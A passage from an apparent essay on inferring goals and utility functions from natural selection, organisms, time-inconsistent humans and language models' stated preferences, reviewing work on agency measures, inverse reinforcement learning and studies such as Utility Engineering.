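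But the lizards don't follow the neutral cycle of the equations above. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) estimated the payoffs from annual censuses that began in 1990. They confirmed that the three colours beat one another in a circle and recovered the observed cycle of four to five years, but they also found that each colour does worst against its own kind. This pulls the population towards a fixed mixture of all three. Without weather and chance, some function of the state would therefore keep rising, and it would measure how close the population is to that mixture. An extraction procedure that returned this function would be attributing a preference for variety to natural selection.

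The colours may also be the wrong types to count. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, looked for the three gene variants that earlier models had assumed and found two. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of one variant. Forty-two of the 45 blue males and 16 of the 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the other. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with this second variant turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Consistent with this, the frequencies of blue and yellow males rose and fell together over 14 years of surveys.

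This flexibility makes the game more stable. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the three-variant model lost a variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of trials. The two-variant model lost one in 3% of trials when 40% of the males with the second variant turned yellow. If Corl and colleagues are right, part of the response to circumstances that seemed to come from selection happens in individual lizards.

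Biologists at Stanford and Yale set up a similar circle in the laboratory with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin called colicin, which kills the second, sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the third strain, whose resistance to the toxin makes it worse at taking up nutrients. The resistant strain in turn outgrows the toxin producer, which grows more slowly because it carries the toxin genes.

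The outcome depended on whether the cells stayed where they were. The biologists grew some of the bacteria in shaken flasks and others on plates, and moved them to fresh containers every day for a week, or about 66 generations. On plates, they transferred the cells with a velvet pad that preserved their positions, and all three strains survived in patches that shifted across the surface as the strains displaced one another. In the flasks, both the sensitive strain and the toxin producer fell below detectable levels. The same happened on plates when the biologists scrambled the pattern by pressing each plate onto the velvet at several angles.

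The flasks therefore ended up with only the resistant strain, which had doubled 59% as many times in a day as the sensitive strain when the two competed directly. If fitness means growth rate in a flask without toxin, selection had eliminated the fittest strain. The sensitive strain was less fit only while the toxin producer was present, and the toxin producer had also nearly disappeared by the end of the week.

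Aggressiveness isn't reliably an advantage either. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* discusses "survival of the weakest", in which a rock player that displaces scissors more slowly may be less likely to die out, because scissors keep paper in check and paper threatens rock. When restrained and aggressive rock players compete, the aggressive ones may still win, but restraint can evolve if offspring stay close to their parents.

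### What the measures need

To calculate Kosoy's $g$ for a system, we need to know its boundary, what observations come in, what actions go out, and what else the system could have done.

A cattle breeder provides all of this. Suppose she looks at 100 cows and breeds from the ten that give the most milk. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to choose ten cows from 100, so her choice has a $g$ of 44 bits if "more milk" is her goal. If she does the same for ten generations, her score is 440 bits, far more than it takes to write down the goal.

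Suppose that 100 wild cattle face a hard winter and the ten with the thickest coats survive. An analyst could treat the winter as a breeder, with the herd as its observation and the survivors as its choice. The winter would then also score 44 bits for the goal of thick coats, and a detector could in this way rate evolution above a person. But the MATS group's formula requires exchanging the program inside the agent's boundary for another, and the imaginary boundary around the winter contains no program that we could exchange while the cold and the cattle stayed the same.

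Choosing "fitness" as the goal makes this worse. If an animal's fitness is the number of offspring it actually leaves, then types that leave more offspring become more common as a matter of arithmetic, and no other policy is possible. If the goal is instead a high mean fitness for the population, then every policy does equally well in the rock-paper-scissors game, because every state has the same mean fitness, and both $g$ and MEG are zero.

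The agent/device test would also favour a description without goals. A planner that maximised fitness would accept two mutations that are each harmful alone but very useful together. Selection usually removes the first before the second appears. The replicator equation predicts this and is shorter than a description with a goal and a planner, which predicts the wrong outcome.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and still does so after being disturbed. The definition doesn't require actions or alternative policies. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies. So does a growing tree, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after being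 knocked off course.

The neutral rock-paper-scissors cycle fails for the same reason as the satellite. Adding a few scissors players moves the population onto a different cycle, and it stays there. The shaken flasks qualify over the range of starting mixtures that end with only the resistant strain. The lizards probably qualify too. In 1999 biologists released laboratory-bred lizards on three rock outcrops, with a different colour gene most common on each. Within ten generations the new populations' cycles had synchronised with the original one, though Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the populations' shared climate.

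Flint's definition therefore fits many cases of selection well, but it doesn't justify extracting a utility function from them. It gives a target set for one population in one environment, and the same three bacterial strains had different targets in a flask and on a plate. It also counts the ball in the valley as an optimizing system, though nobody would attribute preferences to the ball.

### The process, the gene and the organism

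Biologists regularly say that organisms, and even genes, want things. The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts some of this talk. His *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) argues that Darwinism rules out a goal for evolution itself but leaves room for goal-directed behaviour in the organisms it produces. For organisms, he requires what he calls unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own reproductive success.

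Some organisms partly fail this condition. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all the sperm that carry a Y. The male has far fewer sperm, but the X chromosome gets into more of his offspring. A biologist who assumed that everything about the fly served its reproduction would misunderstand this trait.

Wilson, in a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that unity of purpose can settle which things are agents. People have conflicting goals and we still treat them as agents, so unity must be a matter of degree. Wilson's example is a fire ant species in which workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. The behaviour fits the claim that the variant is eliminating its competitor, but it also fits the simpler description that the workers attack certain queens.

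The biologist Andy Gardner thinks that Okasha puts too much weight on whether such descriptions are accurate. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he defends them because they lead to testable predictions. To work out the best form of a trait, a biologist must specify whose goal it serves, but need not assume that the trait has reached that form. Gardner also values Fisher's theorem because, in his view, it identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as its goal without implying that any organism is perfectly adapted. Where relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith criticized the practice of describing evolution in terms of agents and goals as "Darwinian paranoia", and *Agential thinking* recounts Dennett's reply that Godfrey-Smith had hardly argued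 for the charge.

Gardner's defence works for biologists, who take the goal from theory and use it to predict the trait. Extraction infers the goal from behaviour, so a goal that is useful in biology may still be the wrong answer. A measure of agency should not count the process of selection as an agent. Okasha and Gardner disagree on much, but Gardner's agents are organisms, groups and genes, not the process that shapes them.

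Genes should usually get the same answer. According to Wilson's review, Okasha finds neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour in genes, so only their adaptations could justify treating them as agents. Gardner regards a gene as a particular piece of DNA with its own interests, which can depend on whether the gene came from the mother or the father. Some genes do act differently depending on which parent they came from. But if such a gene has two possible effects, it has only four possible policies, so its $g$ can't exceed 2 bits under a uniform baseline, and it takes more than 2 bits to write down the goal "make more copies".

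A measure of agency can fit a goal, with some error, to an animal that reaches the same end in various ways. The goal it extracts should be what the animal's behaviour tracks, which is seldom fitness. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day in response to light. The movement probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. They would still follow the light under an artificial lamp, so a procedure that could experiment with lamps should return a preference about light, not descendants.

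Even a utility function that closely fits an animal's behavior can be misleading if a parasite influences that behavior. When a liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A procedure applied only to the ant's behavior on these evenings would attribute to the ant a desire to be at the top of the grass, and acting on that result would help the fluke.

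## People

Kosoy and the MATS group designed their extraction procedures for people, so errors about people matter most. Laboratory tests suggest that most people's choices are close to transitive. But people depart from coherent preferences in other regular ways. One of the best studied is that they change their minds as a date approaches.

### Preferences that reverse with time

Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explain this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k=1$, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. When the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait.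 The preference reverses nine days before the first payment.

Exponential discounting multiplies a payment's value by the same factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay. It never produces a reversal, because moving both payments a day closer raises their values in the same proportion. No other kind of discounting has this property.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which a reversal can leave the person worse off. Buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, the health that follows is worth 30, and going home is worth 0. With $k=1$ and one time step between stages, the whole plan is initially worth $-1-\tfrac{16}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=1$, so it beats going home. Once the person has paid for the membership, exercising is worth $-16+\tfrac{30}{2}=-1$, so going home is better.

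Her behavior depends on how she deals with this conflict. In the table, her four possible policies (buy or don't buy, and exercise or go home if she has a membership) are equally likely under the baseline. Each policy's score is the undiscounted total of her rewards.

| How she plans | What she does | Total reward | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute: sticks to her first plan | Buys the membership and exercises | 13 | 2 bits |
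| Naive: wrongly expects to stick to it | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 | 0 bits |
| Sophisticated: foresees that she would give up | Goes home without buying | 0 | 0.42 bits |

All three women have the same rewards and the same impatience, but the naive one gets the worst possible result by her own rewards. The goal that best explains her behaviour, with a $g$ of 2 bits, is to own a gym membership and not use it. A helper acting on that goal would renew her membership every year and stop her from going to the gym.

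MEG gives her actual rewards the maximum score, 1.39 nats for two decisions, as it did for the mouse that avoided cheese. If we allow only positive values of $\beta$, her rewards score zero.

### Including the bias in the model

If the observer knows that people discount hyperbolically, it can take this into account. Evans and colleagues modelled a person who picks action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

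$$C(a\mid s,d)\propto e^{\alpha\,EU_{s,d}[a]},\qquad EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+E\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how reliably she picks the best action, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is what she expects to do there. A naive planner predicts $a'$ using delay $d+1$, even though the delay will be zero when she chooses. A sophisticated planner uses zero for this prediction.

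Their examples take place in a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Beth avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the cafe.

The program assigns a probability to each combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of planner, and updates these by Bayes' rule. It infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

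In a third example, a person eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model that doesn't account for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. The program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, because one of the person's three routes looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's, but they had already seen evidence that both women liked the cafe. People without this evidence more often suggested a mistaken belief or a simple preference.

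These experiments compare the program's guesses with people's guesses, and nobody knows what an imaginary diner really wants. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard. Their program also had a short list of biases to choose from, which made its task much easier.

### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has no such list. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's rewards into a policy, including all of her intelligence and all of her biases. The observer already knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$. Their argument goes as follows:

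1. Every reward function fits, because some planner ignores the reward it receives and always produces $\pi$.
2. Observation alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its result at least half as bad as the worst possible shortfall.
3. An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. But running any pair that fits produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$ itself.
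4. Three absurd pairs are almost exactly that short, because each adds only a few lines of program to $\pi$. One combines a greedy maximiser with a reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does. Another combines a greedy minimiser with the negative of that reward. The third combines an indifferent planner, which follows $\pi$ regardless, with a reward of zero for everything.
5. If $(p,R)$ fits, then so does $(-p,-R)$, where the planner $-p$ treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The two pairs have nearly the same length, because all that separates them is a program that flips two signs.

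All of these pairs fit the naive gym-goer:

| Planner | Reward function | What a helper maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | −1 for buying, −16 for exercise, 30 for health | Get her to exercise |
| Greedy maximiser | 1 for each choice she makes, 0 for the alternative | Buy the membership and keep her at home |
| Greedy minimiser | −1 for each choice she makes, 0 for the alternative | Not buy the membership |
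| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Naive discounter with the sign flipped | 1 for buying, 16 for exercise, −30 for health | Buy the membership and keep her at home |

The proof shows that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the true pair is considerably more complex, partly because a true account of someone's biases would contain a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

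The conjecture has limited importance because, even if the true pair were as short as the absurd ones, a preference for simplicity would not distinguish between them. In any case, it cannot distinguish the true pair from the same pair with its signs flipped.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has the same problem with signs. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive removes the tie, but that assumption comes from the analyst, not the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They note that people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions. The short list of planners that Evans and colleagues used is another such assumption.

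### How much competence to assume

Kosoy's measure relies on a strong assumption of this kind, that a person is good at getting what she wants. This assumption and the penalty on long utility functions together exclude all of the absurd pairs. The assumption also excludes the true pair with its signs flipped, because a competent person scores badly on the negative of her own rewards.

Kosoy conjectures that this assumption is enough to determine the goals of a sufficiently intelligent agent. Suppose that a policy scores at least $g$ by a utility function $U$ with beliefs $\zeta$, and also by another utility function $\tilde U$ with beliefs $\tilde\zeta$. Let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi^*$ be the best policies for the two pairs. The conjecture is that for any $\varepsilon>0$, if $g$ is large enough, then

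$$E_{\zeta\tilde\pi^*}[U]\ \ge\ E_{\zeta\pi^*}[U]-\varepsilon.$$

A helper that optimised the wrong one of the two would then lose at most $\varepsilon$, as measured by the right one. A commenter objected that this doesn't show that anyone could infer $U$. Kosoy replied that the aim is to act well according to the unknown $U$, which doesn't require identifying it. She hopes for a theorem about a person who does as well as possible with limited computing power, and a helper that has more computing power and pursues the same goal. She also said that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

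Even a correct version of the conjecture might not help with people. It covers agents whose $g$ is high enough, but we can't choose a person's $g$. If it is too low, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ could be large. Nobody has measured a person's $g$, but the naive gym-goer's is zero over her two gym decisions.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* also assumes that people are competent enough that their irrationality lowers $g$ without distorting the extracted goal. It suggests that this assumption could fail if people score very low by the utility functions they would endorse.

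Extraction could treat the gym-goer's lapse as a mistake or as part of her goal. Suppose she handles the rest of her life well, so that her real goal has a high $g$. A clause that rewards her for not using her membership would add at most 2 bits, fewer than it takes to write the clause. Extraction would leave it out and treat her lapse as a mistake, as the MATS group expects. But if she starts and abandons a hundred such schemes, a single 30-bit clause about starting and abandoning things could add as many as 200 bits under a uniform baseline, and the habit would become part of her extracted goal.

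With a baseline weighted by simplicity, the clause's gain would only roughly offset its added complexity, so the procedure couldn't show whether she has a bad habit or a taste for abandoned projects.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In machine learning, inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even when researchers know exactly how a person plans, several reward functions can fit the person's behaviour. Suppose a man can either eat cake today or go for a walk. The cake is worth 6 to him. The walk is worth nothing in itself, but it will make him feel well tomorrow, which is worth 10. He halves the value of anything a day away, so the walk is worth 5 and he usually eats the cake. He would behave in exactly the same way if the walk itself were worth 5 and feeling well tomorrow were worth nothing.

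A helper that shares his impatience can use either function, because both rank his options the same way. But a helper that wants to correct for his impatience will add up the rewards without discounting, and the two functions then rank the options differently. The cake totals 6 under both functions, while the walk totals 10 under the first and 5 under the second.

One can construct such pairs by choosing any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and changing the rewards to

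$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the example, $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\Phi=10$ in the state that follows the walk. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under exponential discounting, behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a change of this kind. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for naive and sophisticated planners with any pattern of discounting. They also show that in almost any environment with a fixed horizon, even with unlimited data, a helper that discounts the first step differently from the person will find rewards that fit the person's behaviour equally well but recommend different policies.

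Observing the man in other environments can help. If he could feel well tomorrow without going for a walk, his choices would reveal how much he values the walk itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof from 2022 that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments is usable in new ones, even when the observations don't determine it completely. But the observer still has to know how the man plans.

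In practice, the observer's model of the person will be at least slightly wrong. Suppose a woman's daily discount factor is 0.98 and an analyst assumes 0.99. If she is indifferent between something worth 1 today and a reward in 100 days, the later reward is worth $1/0.98^{100}=7.5$ to her, but the analyst will infer a value of $1/0.99^{100}=2.7$. A helper that used the analyst's figure would give up the later reward for anything worth 3 today.

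*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies such errors in general. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order. It works out how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the distance between the inferred and the true reward exceeds a given limit. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

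*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concedes that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. It cites an experimental study in which better models of human biases reduced the errors in the inferred rewards. It also reports that attempts to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one ran into serious practical difficulties.

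*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about people who are slightly mistaken about the objective, or whose choices are more or less random than the observer assumes. With enough data, the reward learned from such a person performs about as well in new environments as the person would. This requires that a single reward function close to the true one explain the person's behaviour in every environment. A naive discounter generally won't meet that condition, because her mistake depends on when the costs and benefits arrive. A helper that performs about as well as the person may also repeat the person's mistakes.

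Most of this research also assumes that a person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers rewards from someone who is still learning how to act. For example, a newcomer who tries ten restaurants in ten days may have strong preferences but not yet know which restaurant satisfies them. An observer who assumed a fixed policy would conclude that the newcomer was indifferent or wanted variety.

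### What people pursue and what they would endorse

Even a perfect account of what a person pursues might not be a good guide for a powerful helper. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that includes a strong desire to smoke may predict this person's behavior very well and still fail to identify what they value.

A commenter on Kosoy's scheme raised a more general objection. Suppose $U_1$ measures happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, and $U_2$ measures what people would call happiness if they were much wiser, which excludes keeping brains happy in vats. Ordinary human behaviour promotes both about equally, so $g$ is about the same for both, but $U_1$ is probably shorter. If it is 100 bits shorter, Kosoy's rule makes it $2^{100}$ times as probable, and a helper that acted on $U_1$ would prefer to keep brains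 happy in vats.

One reply is that a policy also covers situations that never arise, and most people would refuse to enter a vat. But this refusal hardly affects $g$ if offers of vats are very unlikely in the person's world, because $g$ depends on expected utility, which weights each situation by its probability. The observer could give such hypothetical choices more weight, but would then have to decide which ones matter.

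*Finding Goals in the World Model* would draw on everything the AI had learned about what the operator would do in hypothetical situations, including from psychology and moral philosophy. That would help with the smoker, because saying "I want to quit" and buying nicotine patches are also behaviour. But the procedure would still need a rule for weighing these actions against smoking. Evans and colleagues treat the person's undiscounted utility as the true preference, which favours the plan to quit over the decision to light up. Many smokers would agree with that choice, but it is a normative assumption.

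Asking people to reflect may not produce a stable answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. If a person could reach different conclusions depending on which argument they heard first, several utility functions could each count as the one they would endorse. A procedure could return all of these functions, as it could for a committee, and act only where the functions agree.

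### Outcomes worse than not existing

Kosoy's framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, originally had a more basic problem with human preferences, because it couldn't represent a preference for not existing over existing in misery. It describes the world in terms of which computations the world runs. A person's experience of a red room is one computation, and their experience of a green room is another. A loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, assigns a number to each possible set of running computations.

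The original version required that running more computations never increase the loss. For someone who could only ever experience a red room or a green room, this means

$$L(\text{neither})\ \ge\ L(\text{red only}),\,L(\text{green only})\ \ge\ L(\text{both}).$$

Having neither experience must be at least as bad as any other outcome, whatever happens in the rooms. So for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, no outcome can be worse than death. For any agent, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of the universe, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse.

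The requirement followed from how the framework determined which computations were running. The framework could show that the physical world was running a given computation, but never that it wasn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal more computations. An agent judges each policy by the worst case it can't rule out, so if an additional computation could do harm, the agent would have to assume that computation was running no matter what the agent did.

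A patient might refuse treatment that would prolong a painful illness, and her only reason might be her own suffering. Extracting her preferences within the original framework would require treating her refusal as a mistake, and a helper acting on those extracted preferences would keep her alive. Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. She said every solution she knew of at the time required accepting something philosophically strange.

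Her revised version starts from the possibilities in which as few computations are running as the agent's beliefs allow. A hypothesis can now include the claim that a particular computation is not running, so the loss no longer has to fall as more computations run, and the agent can count misery as worse than nothing. The revision also allows more kinds of self-interest. In the original version, a selfish agent with several copies of itself could care only about the copy that was best off.

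The revised framework introduces two problems. Narrowing down an agent's beliefs about physics can add possibilities about which computations are running, which should never happen. An agent that starts with no idea how computations relate to physics will also become certain that the two are unrelated.

A procedure built on the revised framework could represent the patient's preference but would still have to infer it from her behaviour. She may believe that the months ahead would be worse than nothing, or she may be naively discounting good months that would follow the painful ones. Either would lead her to refuse the treatment, but a helper should respect her refusal in the first case and might try to change her mind in the second.

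## Language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict text that millions of people wrote, and then usually train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. The trained model can still write as a pirate or a senator if prompted to, so before asking what a language model wants, we have to decide whether we mean the model or the character it is writing as.

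A language model's weights define a policy for every possible prompt. The assistant is the character the model produces when the prompt doesn't specify another, so its policy covers only some of them. The policy within a single conversation is narrower still, because what the user has already written affects everything that follows.

The character a language model is told to play can greatly change the goal extracted from it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each character's choices. The functions for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The weights were the same for every character, so no single ranking of outcomes describes them. "Do what the character in the prompt would want" describes them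 better, but someone trying to help the model achieve that goal couldn't act on it without a prompt.

Most studies measure the assistant. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes two views of the assistant. The first is that a language model is a superposition of possible characters with no stable identity. The second is that the model has stable values of its own, which emerge as models get larger.

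### Fitting a utility function to stated choices

The best-known evidence for stable values comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

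They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the amount it typically varies:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the predicted probability of choosing the outcome with the higher average is 84%.

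In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better and cycles were rarer. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly depended on how the questions were presented. Each model's utilities remained highly correlated across versions when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of programming work.

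Their most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They never offered the model this trade. They inferred it by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the gap between their constants. When $a$ is small, the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, and a mild preference produces a large exchange rate. For example, if $a=0.2$ and the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, although the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers were equal. A large exchange rate may therefore mean that the model's choices are insensitive to the number of lives.

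GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do, so a good fit on one occasion doesn't establish a fixed goal over time.

### What forced choices leave out

The models could answer only "A" or "B", so they couldn't reply that two outcomes were equally good or that they had no way to compare them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much this matters by asking GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in every pair of countries. The model consistently valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but on a four-point scale without one, its answers produced a ranking of countries much like the one in the earlier study.

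GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities may reflect a slight bias that it shows only when it has to choose between them. Even so, an assistant that acted on the ranking would favour some nationalities over others, whereas GPT-4o treats them alike whenever the question allows it.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When it asked for their stated preferences, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. "Equal preference" expresses indifference, while "depends" may mean that the question left out something important. Neither answer supports a strict ranking, and the study excludes both from its rankings because they would leave too many ties.

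The order of the options can also affect the answer. When a choice is close, some models always pick "A", or always pick "B", whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference. They show that counting such answers as an even split makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better in a wide range of models. This improvement is a good reason to average over both orders, but it doesn't establish that the models are indifferent. Averaging would also produce an even split for a model that always answered "A" because it couldn't compare the outcomes at all.

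### Making one option better

Slightly improving one option affects indifference and a preferential gap differently, as in the example of the extra dollar. Ajavi and colleagues built a similar test from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, they had a language model write a "value ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder about a new drug could run from relieving one symptom to curing the disease. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another language model.

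They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement. Each ladder and statement together give a curve of seven percentages, and the monotonicity score is the share of curves that never fall as the outcome improves. These are the scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering):

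| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one, which goes against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

The scores make the models look more erratic than they were, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any step. If dips were independent, a 5% chance of one at each of the six steps would lower the score to about 74%. For Nano without reasoning, the chance would be about 20% per step. The test is also too lenient, because a curve that stays at 50% from the worst version to the best passes, even though we would expect that curve from a model that can't compare the outcome with the statement. Ajavi and colleagues add measures of the overall trend to help separate such cases.

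### One noisy ranking or several?

When a model contradicts itself, it may be following one ranking with random errors or switching between several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested these explanations on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life and jokes by funniness, and chose which people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each set had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

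The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Choices based on a single ranking satisfy this condition if the same kind of random error affects every item. Nearly all the models violated the condition on nearly all the tasks by more than chance would explain, and the violations remained when the wording and order were fixed.

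This excludes many models of noise, but not the one that Mazeika and colleagues used, because theirs gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose outcome A has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 4, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.05. The condition fails because B beats C 99.9% of the time and A beats C only 84% of the time, even though the averages rank A above B and B above C.

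Cycles in the majority choices are harder to explain away, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of average utilities produces this pattern.

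Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which the language model picks one of several rankings at random before each answer and follows it with some noise. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. Regenwetter and colleagues gave the same explanation for the adviser whose nearest meeting place changed from day to day. Chawla and colleagues call the mixture a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it arises because the training text comes from people with incompatible values.

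For the sacrifice dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for human answers. Gemma 4 31B's number for jokes was higher, at 3.12. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five, so the highest figures are uncertain.

The factual questions are evidence against treating every ranking as a system of values. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about half-lives took about four rankings, even though each isotope has only one half-life. Those rankings more plausibly reflect different ways of guessing than different values, and some of the moral rankings may have a similar origin.

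Asking models for numbers produces another kind of inconsistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate a person's preferences. If a model judges that someone would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also judge that the person would pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. They conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarise the models' answers. These answers describe the person's preferences, not the model's own, but an assistant that relied on them could reach different conclusions depending on how it phrased its questions.

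### Do stated preferences affect the work?

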